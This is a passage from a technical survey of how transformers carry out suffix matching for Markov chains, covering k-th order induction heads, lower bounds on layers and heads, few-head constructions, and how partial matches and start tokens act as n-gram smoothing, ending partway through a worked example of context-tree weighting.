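This is the condition for a full score in the construction, including the one-step offset. The same paper notes that other authors call such a head a long-prefix induction head.

The definition makes most sense for the scores before the softmax. After the softmax, a matching position gets a weight of 1 if it is the only match but 1/2 if there are two, so matching positions do not all reach the same maximum. The definition also specifies only where the head attends most. A head with a small attention scale can satisfy it while giving a large share of its weight to other positions, and the head does not have to copy the token at the matching position. A k-th order induction head therefore also needs a large scale and a suitable value matrix to produce the order-k estimate.

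### One length per head

The query and key matrices determine the length of the suffix a head compares, and they do not change after training. A head built for k = 2 compares two-token suffixes at every position in every sequence, even where one token would be enough or three would be better. The suffix has a fixed length, but it can contain any tokens, and its matches can be anywhere earlier in the sequence.

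A network matches suffixes of several lengths by having one matching head for each length in the same layer. The heads can all use one stack, since a head for a short suffix doesn't use the older letters. For chains in which up to five past letters matter, Zhou and colleagues' construction has five copying heads in the first layer and six matching heads in the second, for the lengths 0 to 5. (They number the heads by n-gram, so their third head compares two letters.) The head for length 0 compares no letters, so all its scores are equal and it returns the overall letter frequencies, which in the example are 3/9 for a, 4/9 for b and 2/9 for c.

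In the variable-order chain with the relevant suffixes a, c, ab, bb and cb, the sequence ends in "a b" at position 9, so the head for length 2 has the appropriate estimate. At position 8 it ends in "c a", where only the a matters. The head for length 1 can then use both earlier occurrences of a, while the head for length 2 can use only one earlier "c a". All the heads operate at every position, and the feed-forward layers must determine how much weight each estimate gets.

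To do that well, the network needs the number of cases behind each estimate, which the softmax has removed. Zhou and colleagues therefore have most of the matching heads copy a second letter, the one just before each earlier occurrence of the suffix. In the example, the letters before the three earlier b's are a, a and b, so two thirds of the earlier b's were part of an "a b". A chain of such fractions, together with the length of the sequence, is enough to recover the counts.

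## How many layers and heads matching requires

Suffix-matching heads, like induction heads, appear in the second layer or above because a key in the first layer contains no information about the tokens before its position.

A small change to the attention formula removes this obstacle. The version in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) lets a head use keys and values from the neighbouring position as well as its own. Pairing the key from position j − 1 with the value from position j directly gives the induction circuit's one-step offset, so one layer with one head is enough. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) mentions that a single Mamba layer can similarly compute count-based estimates for Markov chains. Mamba mixes neighbouring tokens before its main step instead of using attention.

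### The limit on a single layer

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a one-layer transformer with standard attention must be very large to do even one-token matching. In their version of the task, the network must output the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. They measure size as the product of the number of heads h, the width m of the vectors and the number of bits p in each number.

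The proof uses a puzzle about two people. Alice has a string of b bits, and Bob has a number that picks out one of them. Alice may send Bob one message without knowing his number, and Bob must then name the bit. The message must be at least b bits long. If it were shorter, two different strings would produce the same message, and Bob would fail on a bit where they differ.

A one-layer network that solved the induction task would give them a way to play. Suppose Alice has 1 0 1 1 and Bob wants the third bit. They build a sequence in which each of Alice's bits follows a token from Bob. Bob's token is a question mark before the bit he wants and a 0 before the others, and the sequence ends in another question mark:

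0 **1** 0 **0** ? **1** 0 **1** ?

The bold tokens are Alice's. The final question mark has occurred once before, followed by Alice's third bit, so the correct output is the answer to the puzzle.

Alice and Bob can compute this output together. The attention weights at the last position come from a sum over all positions, and this sum splits into Alice's part and Bob's part. In a single layer, the keys and values at Alice's positions depend only on her own bits and their places, so she can work out her part alone. For each head she sends Bob the weighted average of her values, which is m numbers, and the total weight behind it. Bob adds his part and finishes the calculation. Her message has at most C·hmp bits for some constant C. Since n = 2b + 1 is the length of the sequence,

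$$h\,m\,p \;\ge\; \frac{n-1}{2C}$$

The argument fails with two layers because, after the first layer, the vector at each of Alice's positions also contains information about the preceding token, which belongs to Bob. Alice can therefore no longer compute her part without him.

Sanford and colleagues describe the one-layer network as exponentially larger than the two-layer one because two layers can do the task on a text of n tokens with a constant number of heads, a constant width and about log n bits per number. Doubling the length of the text doubles the minimum size for one layer but adds only about one bit of precision for two. The one-layer bound holds for any encoding of tokens and positions and for any computation after the attention step. A single layer can do the task if it copies the whole text into one very wide vector and the feed-forward part does the search, but the width must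 then grow with the text, consistent with the bound.

Nived Rajaraman and four colleagues, in *Transformers on Markov Data*, proved a related bound for the estimates that suffix matching produces. They used a sequence that repeats a 2, one of Alice's bits and one of Bob's bits, and then ends in "2 1". The estimate that 1 comes next is above zero only if Alice and Bob both have a 1 in the same place, and finding that out takes a long exchange of bits. For H heads, width d and a sequence of length T, the result is

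$$2pH + dp + 2 \;\ge\; \frac{T}{3}$$

even if the network only has to get within 1/(3T) of the right value. The paper labels this the 3-gram case, but the proof conditions on two known tokens, so it covers k = 2.

Neither bound explains why the one-layer networks in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues did badly. With eight heads, 64-dimensional vectors and 32-bit numbers, the left side of the inequality is 2,562. The right side is 171 for a window of 512 letters and exceeds the left side only at about 7,700 letters. The theorem therefore does not rule out a solution in networks of that size, and the more likely explanation is that training does not find the brute-force solution.

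### Two layers with many heads, or many layers with one

The circuit from the previous section has two layers, with k copying heads in the first, one for each step back. For a while, experiments suggested that the number of heads had to grow with k. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* reported that networks with a single head per layer did no better on higher-order chains than one-token matching.

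Rajaraman and colleagues trained such networks for longer, on chains with two letters, and got a different result. A two-layer network with one head per layer came close to the best possible loss for k = 4, and a three-layer network did so for k = 8, the longest suffix they tried. They then looked for constructions that could explain how so few heads could be enough.

The first construction uses only attention, with more layers instead of more heads. Each layer before the last merges two neighbouring blocks of tokens into one twice as long. In the sequence a b c a b b c a b, the head in the first layer attends to the current position and the one before it, so position 7 then holds "b c" and position 9 holds "a b". The head in the second layer attends to the current position and the one two steps back, so position 9 now holds "b c a b". A third layer would attend four steps back and make a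 block of eight tokens.

Each head divides its attention equally between the two positions, so it copies their sum. The vector also stores the position's own block separately. Subtracting that block from the sum recovers the older block. Because subtraction is linear, the last layer's query and key matrices can perform it. The last layer then compares suffixes exactly as in the k-head circuit.

Because of the one-step offset, each vector must hold k + 1 tokens. Copying therefore takes log₂(k + 1) layers, rounded up, and matching takes one more, for a total of three layers when k = 3, five when k = 8 and eleven when k = 1,000. The width still grows in proportion to k, since every token keeps its own block. The paper gives the total number of layers as log₂(k + 1), rounded up, which seems to leave out the matching layer. For k = 1 this formula gives one layer, but the paper's circuit for that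 case has two.

The networks that Rajaraman and colleagues had trained were shallower than this. The same paper proves that attention alone could not have produced matching heads in them, provided that every layer before the last attends purely by position. If L is the number of layers and H_ℓ the number of heads in layer ℓ, the last layer cannot contain a k-th order induction head when

$$(H_1+1)(H_2+1)\cdots(H_{L-1}+1) \;\le\; k-2$$

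A head that attends by position adds the same mixture of earlier tokens to every vector, whatever the tokens are. With H heads per layer, each layer can multiply the number of independent mixtures by at most H + 1. If there are too few mixtures, some suffix will have a wrong context that scores at least as high as the right one. With one head per layer, this rules out k = 4 and above for two layers, and k = 6 and above for three. The trained networks exceeded both limits, at k = 4 and k = 8, so they must have used something the theorem excludes. This could be attention that depends on the tokens, a method other than suffix matching, or the nonlinear steps in a standard transformer.

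### Three layers with one head each

*Transformers on Markov Data* also contains a construction that uses a nonlinear step and needs only three layers for any k. It stores the suffix as a single weighted average whose weights triple with each step back. For k = 3, the latest token gets weight 1, the one before it 3, and the one before that 9. A head can produce this average because raising the attention score by about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3) triples the weight after the softmax. The score rises by this amount with each step back, then drops sharply beyond k tokens.

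The average has one entry per letter, and each entry shows where in the suffix that letter occurs. An entry of 4, for instance, can only be 1 + 3, so the letter is in the two latest places. Different suffixes therefore always give different codes. In the nine-letter example, the current suffix "c a b" has the code (3, 1, 9) for a, b and c. (The weights in the head are these numbers divided by 13.) The codes for the three letters before each candidate position are:

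| Position | Three letters before it | Code for a, b, c | Cosine with (3, 1, 9) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | a b c | 9, 3, 1 | 0.43 |
| 5 | b c a | 1, 9, 3 | 0.43 |
| 6 | c a b | 3, 1, 9 | 1.00 |
| 7 | a b b | 9, 4, 0 | 0.33 |
| 8 | b b c | 0, 12, 1 | 0.18 |
| 9 | b c a | 1, 9, 3 | 0.43 |

A plain dot product would not reliably pick out the match. The code (3, 1, 9) has a dot product of 91 with itself but 117 with (0, 0, 13), the code for "c c c", because the second vector is longer. The head needs the cosine, which is the dot product after scaling both vectors to length one. The cosine is 1 only when the two codes are identical, and it is 0.94 for "c c c".

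Layer normalization, a standard step in transformers, does this scaling. It shifts a vector's entries so that they average zero, then divides them by their standard deviation. If the vector also contains a negative copy of each entry, the average is already zero, and dividing by the standard deviation is the same as dividing by the vector's length, up to a constant.

The first layer computes the code for the current token and the k − 1 tokens before it, which serves as the query. The second layer computes the code for the k tokens before the current one, which serves as the key. The third layer compares them. A single head returns only one average per position, so this construction needs an extra layer to handle the one-step offset.

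The width is 6S + 3 for a vocabulary of S tokens, whatever the suffix length k, but the codes need more precision as k grows. The hardest suffixes to tell apart differ only in the last token, which has the smallest weight. For k = 8, the cosine between "a a a a a a a a" and "a a a a a a a b" is about 5 parts in 100 million below 1, which is less than the spacing between 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1. Rajaraman and colleagues estimate that about log T + k bits per number should be enough, up to a constant factor, but they do not prove an error bound for limited precision.

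The code can also rank a partial match above one that agrees in more letters. Against the suffix "c a b", the context "c b a" has a cosine of 0.96, although it agrees only in the oldest letter. The context "b a b" agrees in the two latest letters and gets 0.19. In the block constructions, the score is the number of positions that agree, so "b a b" would score higher. The ranking of partial matches matters only at a moderate attention scale.

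### Two layers with one head each

*What One Cannot, Two Can* (Ekbote, Makkuva and colleagues, 2025) removed the extra layer. An intermediate version keeps the same codes but computes both in the first layer with two heads, so two layers suffice. The final version has one head in each layer. The first layer's head computes only the key code, and the feed-forward part then computes the query code from it.

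At position 9 in the example, the three preceding letters are b, c and a, and the key code is (1, 9, 3). The query code should describe "c a b" instead, which means dropping the oldest letter, moving the other two back one step, and adding the current b.

First, the network finds the oldest letter. Its weight is 9, and the other two weights add up to 4. Subtracting 4 from every entry gives (−3, 5, −1). A ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zero, giving (0, 5, 0), and layer normalization turns this into (0, 1, 0), so the oldest letter is b. This always works because each power of three is greater than the sum of all the smaller ones.

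The rest is arithmetic. Multiplying the key code by 3 moves every letter one step back, much as adding a zero to a decimal number moves every digit one place to the left. The oldest letter now has weight 27, and the network subtracts it. It also adds the current letter with weight 1:

$$3\,(1,9,3) \;-\; 27\,(0,1,0) \;+\; (0,1,0) \;=\; (3,1,9)$$

This is the code for "c a b". A final normalization prepares both codes for the second attention layer, which compares them as before.

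The "two layers" in this result are attention layers. The construction places three feed-forward layers between them, each with its own ReLU and normalization, or two if the second attention layer also normalizes its queries and keys. A standard transformer has only one feed-forward layer there. Two attention layers are therefore enough for any k, but the network is not an ordinary two-layer transformer.

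The table below compares the constructions for a vocabulary of S tokens and a sequence of length T. The bits column shows how the precision grows, ignoring constant factors.

| Attention layers | Heads in each layer | Width | Bits per number | Width for k = 8, S = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | k, then 1 | (k + 2)S + k + 1 | log T | 39 |
| log₂(k + 1) rounded up, plus 1 | 1 | at most 2k(S + 1) + S | log T | at most 67 |
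| 3 | 1 | 6S + 3 | log T + k | 21 |
| 2 | 2, then 1 | 6S + 3 | log T + k | 21 |
| 2 | 1 | 6S + 3 | log T + k | 21 |

The first two constructions store every token separately, so their vectors grow with k. The others keep the vectors small by encoding the tokens in the digits of a few numbers. Each construction matches suffixes of only one fixed length. The full network that Zhou and colleagues built for variable-order chains has D + 2 layers, where D is the maximum suffix length. The first two layers do all the matching, and the rest combine the estimates.

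### Which constructions resemble trained networks

Ekbote and colleagues point out that training by gradient descent may not find suitable weights even when they exist. Attention maps from trained networks give some indication of which constructions training comes close to.

Good evidence supports the k-head circuit when the first layer has enough heads, as in the networks D'Angelo and colleagues trained. Rajaraman and colleagues trained attention-only networks with k heads in the first layer, for k = 2 and k = 3. The first-layer attention patterns depended mostly on position, but in some heads they also varied with the letters. Rajaraman and colleagues suspect that these networks had not finished training, even though the loss had levelled off.

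With only one head per layer, a trained network looks more like the weighted code. *What One Cannot, Two Can* shows attention maps from two-layer networks trained on two-letter chains of order 1, 2 and 3. For order 3, the first-layer head attends only to the three preceding positions, with weights that increase with distance. In the construction, those weights would be 0.08, 0.23 and 0.69, from nearest to farthest. The second-layer head attends roughly to the positions that follow earlier copies of the current three letters.

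The maps do not show what happens between the two attention layers, where most of the construction's computation takes place. A standard feed-forward part has only one nonlinear step, so it could not carry out the three stages as written. It may not need to, because with two letters, the current letter and the three before it can form only 16 strings, few enough for a separate response to each. The precision problem does not arise at k = 3 either, since even the closest codes differ in cosine by about 0.003.

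There is less evidence for merging blocks. The network of Akyürek and colleagues, which also had one head per layer, extended its record by one token per layer instead of doubling it. But it matched only two tokens, and for k = 2 both arrangements take two copying layers, since doubling saves a layer only for longer suffixes.

The three-layer construction would produce two graded stripes in the attention maps, one in each of the first two layers, with the second shifted one step further back. The maps from Rajaraman et al. and Ekbote et al. all come from two-layer networks, so it is still unknown whether the three-layer network that learned chains of order 8 works this way.

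## Partial matches and the start-of-sequence token

The constructions so far are all designed to produce the order-k estimate, which is inaccurate when there are few exact matches. With five possible tokens, there are 25 suffixes of length two, so a sequence of 32 tokens contains on average just over one earlier occurrence of each.

Plain counting also gives probability zero to every token that has not yet followed the suffix. Goodman (2001), in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, imagines a text collection in which "party on" occurs 20 times but "party on Tuesday" never does. The counts give "Tuesday" probability zero after "party on", so a speech recognizer that relied on them could never output the word there, however clear the recording. If prediction is measured by the average of ln(1/p), one occurrence of such a token makes the average infinite.

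Malagutti, Buinovskij and colleagues (2024) recount in *The Role of n-gram Smoothing in the Age of Neural Networks* that n-gram models were the best language models for nearly three decades, and that their success depended on *smoothing*. Smoothing takes some probability from the continuations that have occurred and gives it to others. D'Angelo and colleagues showed that the suffix-matching circuit can smooth in two ways, by letting partial matches contribute and by using the special token that many models place at the start of every sequence.

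### Counting contexts that agree in part

In the exact-match circuit, one attention scale multiplies the number of agreeing places. D'Angelo and colleagues give each place its own score: β₁ for the latest token, β₂ for the one before it, and so on up to β_k. Let M be the set of places where the context before a candidate position agrees with the current suffix, and β(M) the sum of the scores for those places. The head's prediction for token a is then

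$$p(a) = \frac{e^{\kappa}/S + \sum_M e^{\beta(M)}\, N_M(a)}{e^{\kappa} + \sum_M e^{\beta(M)}\, N_M}$$

N_M is the number of candidates that agree in exactly the places in M, and N_M(a) is the number of those with token a at the candidate position. S is the size of the vocabulary. The terms with κ come from the start-of-sequence token and are zero without one.

The sequence a b c a b b c a b shows the effect with k = 2 and a score of ln 3 for each agreeing place, so that each agreement triples the weight. Positions 3 and 6 follow exact copies of the final "a b" and get weight 9 each. Position 7 follows "b b", which agrees only in the latest letter, and gets 3. The other four candidates have no agreement and get 1 each, for a total of 25. The letter c is at positions 3 and 7, so its probability is 12/25, or 0.48. The probability is 11/25, or 0.44, for b and 2/25, or 0.08, for a.

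Exact matching assigns a probability of 0.5 each to b and c and 0 to a. The partial match at position 7 makes c more likely than b, and a now has a small probability although it has never followed a b in this sequence.

The right score per place depends on the length of the sequence. With five equally common tokens and a score of ln 3, exact matches would get about 18 per cent of the weight whether the sequence had 50 tokens or 5,000. But a sequence of 5,000 tokens contains about 200 exact matches, so the head hardly needs the other contexts.

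### The same prediction as a mixture of orders

When all places have the same score β, the formula can be rearranged into a mixture of longer and shorter contexts. Write γ for e^β − 1. A candidate that agrees in r places has the weight

$$e^{\beta r} = (1+\gamma)^r = \sum_{i=0}^{r} \binom{r}{i}\gamma^i$$

The binomial coefficient is the number of ways to choose i of the r agreeing places. So the head in effect counts a candidate once for every set of places in which it agrees, and a set of size i has weight γ to the power i. In the example, γ is 2 and an exact match agrees in two places. The head counts it once for the empty set, with weight 1, once for each single place, with weight 2, and once for both places together, with weight 4. The sum is 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9, as before.

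Adding up these contributions by the size of the set gives three predictions, one for each order:

| Places compared | Matches counted | Weight of each | Share of the mixture | Prediction for a, b, c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 7 | 1 | 0.28 | 2/7, 3/7, 2/7 |
| one (latest or older letter) | 3 + 2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0, 2/5, 3/5 |
| both | 2 | 4 | 0.32 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |

In general, let K_i be the number of matches counted for sets of size i, and q_i(a) the share of them with token a. Without a start token, the prediction is

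$$p(a) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \lambda_i\, q_i(a), \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{\gamma^i K_i}{\sum_{j=0}^{k} \gamma^j K_j}$$

If the whole suffix is new, K_k is zero and the lower orders take over. The circuit needs no separate rule for this case.

### Jelinek–Mercer smoothing and Katz back-off

This mixture closely resembles a method that Frederick Jelinek and Robert Mercer published in 1980. In *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*, Chen and Goodman motivate the method with a weakness of the simplest way to handle unseen word pairs, which is to add one to every count. If neither "burnish the" nor "burnish thou" occurs in the training text, adding one makes them equally likely, although "the" is far more common than "thou". Jelinek–Mercer smoothing instead mixes the estimates from a longer and a shorter context, so an unseen pair gets a higher probability if its second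 word is common.

D'Angelo and colleagues name two differences between this method and the attention head. One, they say, is that Jelinek–Mercer smoothing uses the same mixture weights for all contexts, whereas the head's weights depend on the matches in the current sequence. This difference is smaller than it sounds, because in the versions that Chen and Goodman describe, the weights can depend on how often the context has occurred. Only their baseline uses a single weight for each order. The head doesn't need a separate step to fit many weights on reserved text, since a few scores and the current counts determine them all.

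Katz back-off, from 1987, uses a shorter context only where the longer one has no data. D'Angelo and colleagues describe it as selecting one order for each prediction, and argue that the head approaches this hard rule as its scale grows. The resemblance holds only if the suffix is new, because a sharp head then attends to the best partial matches. If the suffix has occurred before, Katz's method, as Goodman explains, lowers the counts of the words that have followed it and distributes the freed probability among the words that have not, in proportion to their estimates from the shorter context. In the nine-letter example, this would leave some probability for the letter "a", but a very sharp head gives it none.

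The other difference is that the head also counts matches with gaps. If the current suffix is "pulled the lever", the head gives more weight to "pulled a lever", which matches in the first and third positions, than to a context that matches only in "lever". Jelinek–Mercer smoothing and Katz back-off shorten a context only by dropping its earliest tokens, so they would treat both as matches of length one. For k = 5, there are 32 possible sets of matching positions, and only six of them, including the empty set, are suffixes without gaps.

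Older language models also allowed gaps in the context. Goodman tested "skipping" models, which predict a word from a context that leaves out some of the nearest words. Pickhardt, Gottron and colleagues (2014), in *A Generalized Language Model as the Combination of Skipped n-grams*, mixed the estimates from all possible gap patterns in contexts of up to four words. They did this because a rare word near the end of a context makes the whole context rare, and dropping the oldest words does not help until the rare word itself is dropped. In "fed the axolotl some", it is more useful to ignore "axolotl" and keep the rest.

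On English text, their model lowered perplexity by 3.1 to 12.7 per cent against the best standard smoothing method of the time. (Perplexity is the number of equally likely words that would be as hard to predict as the text.) With only 736 kilobytes of training text, the reduction was about a quarter. Gap matches therefore helped most when data was scarce, as it always is for a model learning from a single prompt. In *Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head*, Kim, Mantena and colleagues (2025) go beyond gaps by combining exact matching with a learned measure of similarity between contexts.

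### Pseudo-counts from the start token

In D'Angelo and colleagues' construction, the start token's vector has the entry 1/S for each of the S tokens in the vocabulary, so its dot product with any suffix is the same. The head can therefore give it a constant score κ. Any attention it receives adds the same amount to the prediction for every token.

The head thus behaves as if it had seen some additional cases, spread evenly over the vocabulary. Suppose it should add α such cases for each token. An exact match has the weight e^{kβ} if all places have the score β, so the start token needs αS times that weight:

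$$\kappa = k\beta + \ln(\alpha S)$$

As β grows, partial matches drop out and the prediction approaches

$$p(a) = \frac{N(s,a) + \alpha}{N(s) + \alpha S}$$

where s is the current suffix. This is add-constant smoothing, and the added cases are called pseudo-counts. For α = 1 it is the "add one" method, also known as Laplace smoothing.

In the example, the two exact matches count as two cases and the start token as three. The start token then receives 60 per cent of the attention. With 20 exact matches it would receive only 13 per cent, because its score stays the same while the competition grows. The head can also combine both kinds of smoothing:

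| Method | a | b | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact matches only | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| With partial matches (ln 3 per place) | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Exact matches with start token (α = 1) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Partial matches and start token | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

The last row uses κ from the formula above, so the start token has a weight of 27 and all the letters together have a weight of 25.

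The construction is rather artificial in one respect: the second layer recognizes the start token by its distance from the last position, using a table with one entry per distance. This works for predictions at the end of a sequence of known length, which D'Angelo and colleagues trained their networks to make. A language model predicts at every position, so its heads would have to recognize the start token by the token's content.

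Heads in large language models do put a great deal of attention on the first token, called an attention sink, but the usual explanation is different. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, describes the sink as where a head attends when it has nothing to contribute, because copying from there adds nothing of consequence. *BOS Summary* (2026) reviews work that also treats the sink as a way of doing nothing, but cites a recent analysis according to which the sink carries global information that affects the output.

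The two explanations differ little if the head's output goes straight to the final softmax of a standard transformer. Adding the same amount to every token's score does not change the softmax's result, so the start token's even contribution has no effect. Attention on the start token still leaves less for the matches, so they change the prediction less. A start token with a value of zero would have the same effect.

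### Tests with independent contexts

D'Angelo and colleagues tested both mechanisms on random chains with k = 2 and five tokens, comparing three kinds of two-layer network. In the first, they set all the weights by hand according to the construction, except for the matching scores, which they either fitted or calculated. The other two were their trained disentangled and standard transformers. Training ran for a million steps of 32 sequences each, and only the prediction after the last token counted. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's prediction and the true next-token probabilities, which is zero when the two are identical.

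In the first task, each of the 25 suffixes has its own next-token probabilities, drawn independently from a Dirichlet distribution. This is a distribution over lists of probabilities, and with the setting used here (α = 1) every list is equally likely. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) explains why add-constant smoothing is optimal in this case. The tokens that follow one suffix are independent draws from the same unknown distribution, and other suffixes carry no information about it. The problem therefore splits into 25 separate ones, and the best prediction for each adds α to every count.

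The constructed network with a start token came close to this optimum even with a score of 100 per place, at which partial matches have no influence. Without a start token, the same score reproduced plain counting, which did badly on short sequences. But when D'Angelo and colleagues lowered the score to suit the length of the sequence, the network without a start token also approached the optimum. The trained networks, with or without a start token, behaved like the constructions that came close to the optimum.

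It is odd at first that partial matches help here, since a context that shares one token with the suffix is no more informative than a context that shares none. They help because the tokens after many unrelated contexts are, taken together, spread fairly evenly over the vocabulary. In the prediction they do roughly what the start token does. D'Angelo and colleagues use this to calculate the score, by requiring that the lower orders add α cases per token on average:

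$$\beta \approx \ln\left(1 + \frac{S}{\left(1 + \frac{\alpha S^{k+1}}{T-k-1}\right)^{1/k} - 1}\right)$$

For a sequence of length T = 64, the formula gives a score of about 2.0, so the weights are about 59 for an exact match, 7.7 for a match in one place and 1 for no match. For T = 1,024, the score is 4.4, and an exact match weighs about 7,200 times as much as a context with no match. The formula assumes that all contexts are equally common and independent, which D'Angelo and colleagues call a coarse approximation for k above 1. The substitute is also imperfect, because the tokens after a few dozen unrelated contexts are never spread quite evenly.

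The attention weights support the account. In a sequence of 64 tokens, the trained network without a start token attended to full and partial matches, while the one with a start token attended to exact matches and the start token, as the construction predicts. Before training the network without a start token, D'Angelo and colleagues set its first-layer heads to copy from one and two steps back, but they did not preset the matching in the second layer. Although training could still change the first-layer heads, the copying that remained afterward does not show that training would have found it without this setup.

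### Tests with related contexts

The second task makes partial matches informative. D'Angelo and colleagues first draw a base distribution for the next token. They then draw a distribution around it for each possible latest token. Finally, they draw one for every two-token suffix, around the distribution for the suffix's last token. The distributions for "a b" and "c b" resemble each other because both are drawn around the distribution for b, and a setting of 5 at each level determines how closely. If the distribution for b were known, the best prediction after "a b" would add five cases to the counts, divided in proportion to that distribution instead of evenly.

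All three kinds of network performed about equally well on this task, and all clearly beat add-constant smoothing with any constant. The constructed network had only two trainable parameters, the scores β₁ and β₂, yet it did about as well as networks in which every weight was trainable. This is the best evidence that soft matching accounts for those networks' performance. On this task, the trained networks, including the standard transformer, also spread their attention over partial matches even when a start token was available. So the data determine which kind of smoothing a network learns, at least in these small cases.

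Add-constant smoothing is not a strong baseline for such a task. Chen and Goodman found that it performs poorly on real text, where shorter contexts are informative too, and that Jelinek–Mercer and Katz smoothing do consistently well. The optimal predictor under this prior also has no simple formula, so we can't tell from the baselines how close the networks came to it. D'Angelo and colleagues trained models for nine sequence lengths from 32 to 1,024, and a head whose score is fixed after training may not do equally well at all of them.

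### Why the latest token gets more weight

In the second task, the learned score β₁ was larger than β₂, so a context that matches only the latest token got more attention than one that matches only the older token.

This fits the way the probabilities were drawn. Two suffixes with the same latest token have the same parent distribution, so their probabilities for the same next token are correlated. For a fixed base distribution and the setting of 5, the correlation is 6/11, or about 0.55. It is zero for two suffixes that share only the older token, because they have different parents.

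The head's scores add up, so a match in the older token multiplies the weight by the same factor whether or not the latest token matches. With β₁ = 3 and β₂ = 1, for example, the weights are 55 for an exact match, 20 for the latest token alone, 2.7 for the older token alone and 1 for neither. Setting β₂ to zero would remove the useless preference for matches in the older token alone, but exact matches would then get no more weight than matches in the latest token alone. The trained values are presumably a compromise between ignoring matches in the older token alone and favoring exact matches.

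### Open questions about the weights

D'Angelo and colleagues do not prove that the learned scores are optimal. Their argument about shared parents explains the order of β₁ and β₂ but not their sizes, and the optimal values are unknown for both tasks.

They do prove a weaker result about the form of the comparison. The tokens in these chains are interchangeable, since renaming them all leaves the task unchanged. If a disentangled transformer starts with weights that have this symmetry, and training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps, the symmetry persists. Provided that the first layer copies tokens throughout, the second layer can then only test whether two tokens are the same, so it can't learn separate rules for particular tokens. But the theorem does not determine which positions the head compares. A head that checked the latest token against the older token of an earlier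 context would also satisfy it. Words in a natural language are not interchangeable, so the theorem does not carry over to language models.

The exact results apply to disentangled two-layer networks and Markov chains, and D'Angelo and colleagues leave deeper networks, large models and natural text to future work. Oskin has since measured attention in Mistral-7B, a public language model with seven billion parameters, on passages from four novels. He compared the attention on a token with the head's average attention at the same distance. Averaged over all heads, attention was 1.71 times this baseline for tokens that followed a one-token match, 3.80 times for those after a two-token match, and 4.6 times for those after longer matches.

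These figures show that longer matches attract more attention, but not with the exponential weighting that Oskin sees here too. An exponential rule would multiply the attention by the same factor for each additional token, but here the second token multiplies it by 2.2, and all further tokens together multiply it by only 1.2. The measurement covers only unbroken matches, so it doesn't test whether heads in language models also give weight to matches with gaps.

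## Combining suffixes of different lengths into one prediction

A head that gives weight to partial matches mixes longer and shorter contexts, but its weights depend only on where earlier contexts agree with the current one, not on the letters that followed them. In a variable-order chain, only those letters can show how much of the suffix matters. A network with one head per suffix length can do better because it has a separate estimate for each length, but a later component has to weigh these estimates against each other.

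### Why frequencies are not enough

In the sequence a b c a b b c a b, the estimated probability that c comes next is 2/3 from the length-1 suffix b and 1/2 from the length-2 suffix a b. The length-1 estimate is better if the letter before the current b doesn't affect what follows, but misleading if it does, so no fixed set of weights suits both situations.

The right weights depend on the number of matches, but a letter has a frequency of 1 whether it followed one match out of one or ten out of ten. Suppose the alphabet has two letters and the next-letter probabilities come from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 1/2. The best prediction then adds 1/2 to each letter's count, so the letter's predicted probability is 1.5/2, or 0.75, after one match and 10.5/11, or about 0.95, after ten.

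Counts matter again when we compare suffixes of different lengths. Suppose a and b are equally common overall, and b has followed the current letter every time so far. One case is no evidence that the current letter matters, but ten are strong evidence, because ten b's in a row would have a probability of about 1 in 1,000 if it made no difference.

Prediction by partial matching, the older compression method that did badly on variable-order chains, uses counts but not this comparison. Zhou and colleagues illustrate it with the first seven letters of the sequence, a b c a b b c, and a maximum length of two. The suffix "b c" has occurred once before, followed by a. The method adds one imaginary case, called an escape, to cover letters that have not yet followed the suffix, so a gets a probability of 1/2. For b, the method multiplies the escape probability of 1/2 by another 1/2, because b has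 never followed the shorter suffix "c" either. It then multiplies by b's overall share, which is three of eight cases counting the escape, to get 3/32. The method always starts with the longest suffix, whether or not the extra letters have ever improved a prediction.

### Context-tree weighting

Context-tree weighting (CTW) averages over all possible context trees, weighting each one by how well it explains the sequence so far. With three letters and a maximum suffix length of 5, there are about 6 × 10²⁵ trees, but they are all built from the same 364 suffixes, so the algorithm needs only two numbers per suffix.

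The first number is the probability of all the letters that have followed the suffix s, on the assumption that s is final, meaning that no earlier letter matters. Under this assumption, the letters are independent draws from one unknown distribution. Their joint probability is the product of the predictions that add-constant smoothing would have made along the way:

$$p^e(s) = \prod_{t} \frac{N_t(s, x_t) + \alpha}{N_t(s) + \alpha S}$$

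Here t runs over the positions directly after each occurrence of s, N_t counts only the cases before t, S is the alphabet size, and α is the Dirichlet parameter.

The second number drops the assumption and averages over the ways in which the tree could continue from s. Write qs for the suffix s with the letter q in front, and λ for the probability that a suffix is final. Then

$$p^w(s) = \begin{cases} p^e(s) & \text{if } s \text{ has the maximum length } D \\ \lambda\, p^e(s) + (1-\lambda)\prod_q p^w(qs) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

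The algorithm starts with the longest suffixes and works down to the empty one. The value for the empty suffix is the probability of the whole sequence, averaged over all trees. This is why CTW is optimal when the trees come from this random process with the same λ and α.

A small example shows the calculation. Take the sequence a b a b a b a with an alphabet of two letters, D = 1, λ = 1/2 and α = 1/2. CTW takes the first a as given, because nothing precedes it, which leaves six letters to explain:

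| Suffix | Letters that followed | Predictions along the way | p^e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | b b b | 1/2 · 3/4 · 5/6 | 5/16 |
| b | a a a | 1/2 · 3/4 · 5/6 | 5/16 |
| empty | b a b a b a | 1/2 · 1/4 · 1/2 · 3/8 · 1/2 · 5/12 | 5/1024 |

Only two trees are possible. If the current letter doesn't affect the next one, the six letters have a probability of 5/1024. If it does, their probability is the product of the values for a and b, which is 25/256, or 20 times as high. The two trees were equally likely beforehand, so the order-1 prediction has a weight of 20/21.

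After the final a, the order-1 prediction for b is 3.5/4, or 7/8, and the order-0 prediction is 3.5/7, or 1/2. Together they give

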